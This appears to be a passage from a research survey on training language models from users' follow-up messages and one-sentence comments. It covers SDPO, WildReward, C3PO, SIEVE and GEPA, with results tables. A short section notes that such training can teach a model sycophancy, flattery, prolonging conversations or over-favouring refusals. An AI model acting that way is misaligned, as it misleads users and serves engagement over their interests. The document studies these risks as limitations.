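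Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on how it is defined. Three teams studied WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in exchange for sharing their logs. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) classified 17% of follow-up messages as negative and 1% as positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) reported that in about 36% of follow-ups, users tried the same request again and included feedback. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) manually read 34 of the conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. A message that refines the request can count as feedback or as a new request, and is often both.

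### The next message as hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid having to classify messages by applying SDPO, the self-distillation method in which a model with feedback in its prompt reassesses an answer written without it. They split a conversation into interactions, each with a history $x$, an answer $y$ and the user's next message $o$. The teacher's prompt includes $o$ and an instruction to use this future message as a guide. Each token's advantage is again the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the message to its probability without it.

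In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Without the message | With the message | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| , | 0.70 | 0.05 | -2.64 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | -0.41 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | -0.01 |
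| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | -0.01 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The answer first breaks the instruction at the comma, so the comma gets most of the penalty. The later words get little, because the teacher computes each token's probability given the tokens before it. After "YES, water is", the teacher gives "wet" a high probability even when its input includes the complaint. Training uses only the tokens that occur in the answer, so it makes stopping after "YES" more likely indirectly, by lowering the comma's probability.

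If the next message is unrelated to the answer, the teacher and the student should agree. In another example, a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 times 4, and the advantages were close to zero throughout. The method therefore filters out many irrelevant messages without a separate classifier.

### Results on real conversations

The training data came from WildFeedback, a subset of about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen for signs of feedback. About 14,000 conversations with a follow-up message yielded around 50,000 interactions. The table compares models before and after training on these interactions, and includes a model trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

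| Test | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after WildFeedback | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after WildFeedback | Qwen3-8B, after random WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
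| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and code. Qwen3-8B improved on every test, by smaller amounts. When the conversations were not filtered, its AlpacaEval gain fell from 2.6 to 1.4 points and its score on hard prompts dropped slightly, so filtering still helps. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained about one point on AlpacaEval.

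GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the trained models learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. Imitating the logged answers can't explain the gains, because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on them cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. The researchers did not run a control with messages from unrelated conversations, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from what the users said.

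Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results for SDPO when they compared it with their own method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They trained models on logged conversations with simulated users. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered that of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method, which splits each message into parts and treats them differently, raised the scores to 55.9 for Qwen and 53.2 for Ministral.

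### The link to a hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO's advantage contains the kind of reward that RLHF maximises, even though nobody states it. Let $r(x, y, o)$ be the hidden reward to the user of continuing with message $o$ after answer $y$. They assume first that users tend to choose messages with a high reward:

$$p(o \mid x, y) = \frac{p(o \mid x) \, \exp\big(r(x, y, o)\big)}{Z(x, y)}$$

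Here $p(o \mid x)$ is how likely the message is before the user sees the answer, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second assumption is that the model with the message in its prompt behaves like a Bayesian posterior:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

Dividing by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, taking logarithms and averaging over the messages that the answer might draw gives

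$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\Big] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the user's average reward after answer $y$. They conclude that SDPO can be seen as implicitly maximising this reward.

The second assumption fits the YES or NO example badly. Long answers draw the complaint "I said YES or NO only" far more often than one-word answers do, so a true posterior given that complaint would make long answers more probable. Feedback-conditional policies work that way, so they write bad answers when the prompt contains criticism. SDPO instead improves the answer, because the model treats the complaint as an instruction. Another problem is that $\log Z$ depends on the answer, so unlike the similar term in DPO, it doesn't cancel when two answers are compared. If an answer became more rewarding by the same amount whatever the user said next,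 the right-hand side would not change. The result therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it serves the user.

### Adapting to one user

The same update can adapt a model to a single user. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B summarise Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B played the user and judged the results. The trained model won more than 85% of comparisons with its original version after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. It did about as well as the original model did when its prompt stated the user's preferences. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

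In a longer test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played users with three compatible preferences, such as a dislike of emojis, introducing one preference at a time. Qwen3-8B learned each preference within 500 interactions and retained the earlier ones.

Learning from real users would be slower, because the simulated users were told to comment briefly on the answer's style and on nothing else. Li and colleagues compared two training sets and found that the first feedback on a task was specific and usable for 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% with real ones. If 18% of a real person's follow-ups contain explicit feedback, as in Peng and colleagues' sample, collecting 50 such messages would take about 280 follow-ups, and many of those would concern facts rather than style. The judge was also told to ignore factual accuracy, so the win rates would not show whether the casual summaries had become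 less correct.

Other methods give the model more information than the latest message. Jin and colleagues summarise each user's past conversations in a short description, or persona, and put it in the prompt. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), teacher and student share a running set of hypotheses about the user, but only the teacher sees the next message. Sharing the hypotheses should make the teacher's behaviour easier for the student to learn.

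### A reward model from users' reactions

Peng and colleagues use follow-up messages to train a reward model. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorts each follow-up into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. If the evidence is weak, it chooses neutral.
2. Some neutral messages become positive if they resemble a nearby message that expressed satisfaction.
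3. The model checks complaints about refusals and corrects the label if the refusal was justified.
4. The remaining neutral messages drop out, which leaves about 186,000 examples at four levels of satisfaction.

The reward model learns to predict the probability that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

$$R = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\text{level} > k)$$

so probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a score of 2.5. Since the levels describe single answers, the training needs no preference pairs.

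The eight-billion-parameter version performed about as well as reward models trained on preference pairs. It scored 69.7% on a test of resistance to superficial features such as length, compared with 62.8% for the best of those models. It scored 62.5% on predicting human preferences, compared with 64.6% for the best. Those models start from older language models, so part of its strength may come from Qwen3.

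Peng and colleagues then used it to score fresh answers to 20,000 prompts and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. Applying DPO to answers collected in advance brought almost no improvement.

### Do the studies conflict?

Liu and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. From each of two collections, they took 20,000 conversations in which the user seemed dissatisfied. They had the stronger GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again in two versions, one taking the complaint into account and one using only the request. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each version separately. MT-Bench has short questions written for testing, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

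| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Learning from the complaints improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench but worsened them in all four on WildBench. This may be because the models learned to guess at wishes the user had not expressed, which is harmful when a request is already detailed. The automatic detector also added noise. In conversations that the researchers had fully annotated, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback.

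These results are compatible with the gains from SDPO and WildReward, because the baselines differ. Kleine Buening et al. and Peng et al. compare a trained model with its starting point. Liu et al. test whether a complaint adds anything to a new answer from a stronger model, which is much harder to show. The methods also use the user's follow-up message differently. SDPO adjusts the tokens of the existing answer, WildReward keeps only a level of satisfaction, and Liu et al.'s models imitate an entire rewritten answer, including details that nobody could have predicted from the request.

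Jin and colleagues made a comparison closer to Liu and colleagues', with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewriting its own answers. After training with DPO, the version that used the follow-up messages was barely better on general benchmarks, scoring 35.2 on AlpacaEval against 34.7 for rewriting from scratch. The difference was larger when the judge was given the user's earlier conversations, with win rates of 52.0% and 46.3% against ChatGPT's original answers. This suggests that the model mainly learns from the messages what particular users want, which a general benchmark can't measure. But the gains depended on using a reward model to remove bad examples. Without this filter, the improvement in the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that the raw signal is noisy.

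Replying to Liu and colleagues, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that the evaluation was at fault. They had models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the message containing the complaint and in 70% when it didn't. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively. When only the revision Gemini made after seeing the message resolved the complaint, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time.

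Such a bias could explain part of the earlier result, but the evidence is weak. A revision counted as successful if it did what the message asked, which favours a reviser that has read the message. On real conversations, the automatic check also agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody trained a model on the revisions, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit carries over to new requests.

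### Who replies, and when

Follow-up messages come only from people who continue the conversation. Satisfied users and users who have given up may both leave without replying, so silence is hard to interpret. Long conversations supply a disproportionate share of the feedback. After the fifth turn, 83% of the user messages that Jin and colleagues classified were further attempts with feedback. A model trained on these messages therefore learns most from people who were unusually persistent or whose requests were difficult or badly worded.

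The source of the conversations matters too. People often use the LMSYS site to test and compare models, while WildChat reflects more everyday tasks. Messages from many people are more useful than the same number from a few. Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found this when they varied the number of users but kept the amount of data constant. In Jin and colleagues' study, data from 1,268 users worked better than data from 10.

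### Users who are wrong or want flattery

Users sometimes praise bad answers. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because some users thank a model for failing to refuse. Users also complain about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of their data. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. However, on harmless requests, its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the corrections also made it too favourable to refusals.

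Users' factual mistakes are harder to catch. If a user wrongly rejects a correct answer, a sycophantic teacher lowers the probability of that answer, and training passes the error on to other users. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt for interpreting what users say, but have not tested this.

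One of their simulated users disliked empty praise, and the model learned to leave it out. A user who enjoys flattery would presumably teach the model to flatter just as fast. WildReward has a related weakness, because it counts a relevant follow-up question as a good sign. People ask such questions when an answer interests them, but also when it is incomplete, so a policy trained on this signal could learn to keep them talking.

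### Privacy and consent

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but their consent doesn't determine what a company may do with its own customers' messages. People include names, health problems and work documents in their requests. Even if a model is never trained to reproduce a message, distillation can make details from it more likely to appear in answers to other people. Liu and colleagues warn of such leaks, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how companies use this data.

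Personalisation increases the risk because it depends on long user histories. Users could read and delete a persona stored as text, but a change to the model's weights is hard to inspect or undo. Systems that learn continuously also leave less time for checks. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), users' devices send conversations to a server, which trains a personal agent on corrections and repeated requests while the agent is in use.

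### Free feedback in large quantities

User comments can be cheaper than labels even if it takes many comments to replace one label, because each comment costs only its share of storage, filtering and checks. WildReward used 186,000 reactions, and the 2.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B took about 50,000 interactions. For comparison, InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts.

A company with millions of users can do this, but a small laboratory or a specialised service may never collect enough messages. Users also comment only on what they notice. They can see that a program crashes or that an email is too informal, but someone asking about a rare disease often can't tell that the answer is wrong. None of these studies trained the same model on paid preference labels until it reached the same quality, so it is unknown how many labels a thousand ordinary messages would replace.

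## How far a single comment should reach

The methods that learn from users' replies need tens of thousands of messages. But a user may write a single sentence, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," and want it to change every relevant answer from then on and no others. Because the sentence comes without examples, the model has to infer where it applies.

A prompt is in-scope if the comment should change the answer, and out-of-scope otherwise. Overgeneralisation means applying the comment to out-of-scope prompts, for example by dropping emojis from birthday messages too. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes near-scope prompts, which resemble in-scope ones but are out-of-scope. The Python examples below are from that paper.

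| Kind of prompt | No emojis in emails to my boss | Answer Python coding questions with code only |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | Ask my boss by email for Friday off | How can I implement backprop in Python? |
| Near-scope | Invite my sister by email for Friday | What good C++ libraries are there for trees? |
| Out-of-scope | Explain how tides work | When did the Haitian revolution begin? |

### Turning one sentence into a training set

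Stephan and colleagues' method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), has a language model write the missing examples:

1. GPT-4 reads the comment and lists categories of prompts to which it might apply. The experiments used 32 categories per comment.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope prompts. Out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection of mixed questions and instructions.
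3. The model that received the comment answers all the prompts without seeing it.
4. The same model then revises its in-scope answers to follow the comment. Each revision and its original form a preference pair, with the revision as the preferred answer.
5. The model trains on the in-scope pairs and, at the same time, on its own original answers to the other prompts.

The loss combines the two aims:

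$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

The first term is the DPO loss on the preference pairs. The other two are ordinary fine-tuning losses that keep the model close to its earlier behaviour on out-of-scope and near-scope prompts. Raising $\lambda_2$, the weight on near-scope prompts, above 0.1 made the model follow the comment much less and reduced overgeneralisation only slightly.

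The pairs are unusual because the preferred answer always comes from one source and the rejected answer from another. Write $\pi^-$ for the original model and $\pi^+$ for the same model when it revises with the comment in its prompt. Stephan and colleagues prove that the best policy for the DPO term is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}}{\pi^-(y \mid x)^{1/\beta - 1}}$$

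At $\beta = 1$ this is the revising model, and a smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the difference between the revising model and the original. Suppose the original model puts emojis in 80% of emails to the boss, and 20% of the emails still contain them after revision. The best policy uses emojis 20% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but only 1.5% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the optimal rate even lower, although a short training run won't reach it. The formula exaggerates every difference between the two models, so if revisions also tend to be longer, the trained model may become wordier.

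### A hundred comments

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 100 comments, each applied separately. They wrote half of the comments, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. They could check whether an answer complied with simple rules for 14 comments, and used GPT-4 to judge the others.

Adherence measures how much better the new answers to in-scope prompts follow the comment than the original model's answers do, on a scale from -1 to 1. The second column gives the average size of the change on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, where 0 is ideal.

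| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on the revisions | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning on the revisions and on original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the comment in the prompt gave the highest adherence, but it changed many answers that should have stayed the same, even though the prompt told the model to use the comment only where it applied. Compared with this method, C3PO reduced unwanted change by 70% (30% according to the paper's abstract) and adherence by 17%. DPO alone did worst on both measures, so the two additional loss terms also helped the model follow the comment where it applied.

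Each comment was one sentence written by a person, but using it also required 960 near-scope prompts, 960 out-of-scope prompts, a set of in-scope prompts and a separate training run. The study did not measure how many human preference labels would have had the same effect.

GPT-4 also wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both training and testing, so the scores measure how well Mistral learned the scope GPT-4 assigned to each comment. The person who wrote the comment might disagree about whether it applies to a text message to the boss or an email to the boss's assistant. Asking them about a handful of near-scope prompts would settle such cases with little effort, but the experiments did not include this step.

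Users also make more than one comment. C3PO trains a small set of additional weights for each comment and leaves the original weights unchanged. Stephan and colleagues tested ten pairs of comments by adding together the weights for the two comments in each pair, and the model followed both about as well as it had followed each separately. However, they combined only two comments at a time, and conflicts become more likely as comments accumulate.

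### Learning rules from three example requests

*Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, applies a simpler procedure, context distillation, to individual comments. The model writes answers with a comment in its prompt and is then fine-tuned on those answers. On factual and stylistic tasks with very little data, this could outperform both ordinary fine-tuning and leaving the comment in the prompt. But in preliminary tests, problems arose as comments accumulated, including worse performance on rules the model had learned earlier.

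Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, extend the idea to whole collections of rules. Their method needs the rules and three example requests, and generates the rest of its training data:

1. A language model splits the text into separate rules.
2. A base model picks a few rules that belong together, and an instruction-tuned model writes a new request to which they would apply. Instruction-tuned models were unsuitable for the picking because they kept choosing almost the same rules.
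3. The model checks every rule against the new request and keeps only those needed to answer it.
4. The model answers with only these rules in its prompt, and then learns to give the same answer without them.

The third step determines which rules apply to each request. To test it, Asawa and colleagues had Qwen3-8B calculate the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules, such as 15% off books for students. Training on the three example requests alone gave 3% accuracy. With about 8,000 generated requests, accuracy was 30% when the teacher's prompt contained all the rules and 36% when it contained only the relevant ones. In another comparison, with 4,096 requests each, training with only the relevant rules gave 34% accuracy and training with all the rules gave 27%, even though the latter used requests drawn from the same program as the test. Irrelevant rules in the prompt therefore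 still hindered a 2025 model.

The trained model was more accurate than the same model with all 30 rules in its prompt, but it still got most prices wrong. The method also depends on the model already being able to use the rules. Llama 3.1 8B priced only 4.5% of baskets correctly with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training.

"Three examples" therefore counts only the requests that humans supplied, and the model itself generated up to 16,000 more. Unlike C3PO, SIEVE has no loss term to protect other behaviour. Its tests cover only the kind of task it teaches, so they can't show whether a model that has learned about shop discounts now mentions them in unrelated conversations.

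### Improving the prompt and leaving the weights alone

A developer can avoid changing the weights by collecting lessons in the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this for systems built from one or more language model calls. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training tasks.
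2. Collect the model's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of requirements it missed.
3. Have a language model read all this, work out what went wrong and write an improved prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

GEPA chooses which prompt to develop from those with the top score on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on many. GEPA therefore keeps a prompt that is mediocre overall if it alone solves some difficult task, and later versions can build on it. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always developing the prompt with the best average.

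The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
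| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

On average, GEPA scored six points higher than GRPO with about a sixth as many rollouts. The better-known claim of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But GRPO made the model slightly worse on that task, so the original model would have beaten it without any rollouts. The results on HotpotQA and HoVer are more convincing.

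Programs generated the feedback in these experiments, often with access to the correct answer. On HotpotQA, for instance, the feedback listed the documents the system had not yet found. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues suggest using human explanations in the same way. If people also had to score the answers, most of their time would go to validation, because GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results. Ye and Benton found the same imbalance when they used expert judgements to select grading instructions.

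In *Feedback Descent* (2025), a related method, a judge compares each new version of a text with the best one so far and explains the choice, and a model uses the accumulated explanations to write the next version. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that the extra work of explaining is justified because it adds little when rollouts already take substantial resources.

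### What a prompt can hold

A prompt works well for facts and conventions that the model could use if it knew them. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals, so much of the gain came from matching the expected format rather than from better mathematics.

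Lessons in a prompt are also easy to read, delete and move to another model. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini by 9 points.

A skill the model lacks is much harder to put into words. This may be why GRPO did better on AIME, and why optimising the prompt recovered none of the performance gap for stories in Ye and Benton's study. GEPA's first author is also a lead author of *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026), which accepts that prompts alone usually can't match training the weights. Its method alternates between optimising the prompt and training the weights, so that the prompt holds details of the task and reinforcement learning improves the model's general ability.

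With this combination, Qwen3-8B needed a third as many training steps as with reinforcement learning alone to reach the same accuracy on predicting the output of code and on checking facts. In mathematics, with a related model, reinforcement learning alone took 1.4 times as many steps as the combination. At equal performance, the weight updates had also moved the model up to 70% less from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. This matters for overgeneralisation because a developer can remove a task-specific lesson from the prompt when the task changes, but not from the weights.

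Prompts can also become too specific. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that works on the command line. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in a second round with additional tasks, mostly through lessons about individual tasks. After the first round, the agent solved 70.8% of the tasks it had practised, up from 62.5%, but 54.5% of a larger set that included new tasks, slightly below the original agent's 56.8%.

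The evidence is weak. Judging from the percentages, there were probably 22 tasks with two attempts each, which would make the difference a single attempt. Wang and colleagues also work for a company that makes a competing optimiser. Still, the larger set included the tasks on which the prompt had helped, so performance on the new tasks probably fell by more than the overall figure. The lessons were too narrow to help on other tasks, and some may have made performance worse.

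### Letting people correct what a model has inferred

C3PO and GEPA both use a language model to determine how widely a lesson applies, without asking the person who gave the feedback. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show people what a preference model has inferred from their choices and let them correct it.

They start from the familiar problem that a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Someone who picks a quiet family drama over a loud space comedy may want emotional depth, or may just dislike science fiction. Wojtowicz and colleagues first reduce the differences to a few that people would recognise:

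1. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs.
2. It groups the reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions with names, such as "emotional depth" or "action intensity".
3. It compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores.
4. A regression finds the direction that best matches each dimension among the 4,096 numbers that represent an option.

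The preference model then needs only one weight per dimension for each person. After each choice, the screen shows three statements about what the choice seems to reveal, for example that the person loves emotionally rich films. In one version of the experiment, people confirmed or removed each statement. In another, they could change its level on a five-point scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The weights $\theta$ come from minimising

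$$-\sum_{t} \log \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\, u_t^{\top} \theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2} \|\theta - \bar{\theta}\|^2$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_t$ lists how the two options differ on each dimension. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second keeps the weights small. The last pulls them towards $\bar{\theta}$, the average of the weights implied by the person's responses to the statements. The larger $\mu$ is, the more these responses count relative to the choices.

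In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Everyone made 20 choices, and about two thirds in each experiment also responded to the statements. The table shows the change in the model's accuracy at predicting held-out choices.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Named dimensions, plus confirming or removing statements | +4.5 points | -0.7 points |
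| Named dimensions, plus changing the level of statements | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The last two rows show the gain over using the named dimensions without any responses. Most of the improvement therefore came from the dimensions, which required no effort from the participants. However, random dimensions are a weak baseline. The named dimensions did better on dilemmas than dimensions chosen statistically to capture as much variation as possible, and about equally well on films.

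The responses helped most when the model had seen few choices, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated. They were also numerous, with three statements after each of 20 choices, or 60 per person. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not report how much time the statements added or how many more choices would have brought the same gain, so it's unclear whether the statements are a better use of a person's time than more labels.

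People's approval was also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who confirmed or removed statements about their taste in films clearly preferred the resulting profile, but it predicted their choices no better. People may approve a statement because it is plausible or describes who they would like to be.

Applying the method to chatbots will be harder. Fifteen named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between language model answers, compared with about 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues have not tested these dimensions with people or used the edited preferences to train a policy. Each weight also applies to every choice in its domain. A user could lower the weight on emojis, but limiting that change to emails to the boss would require a separate dimension for those emails.
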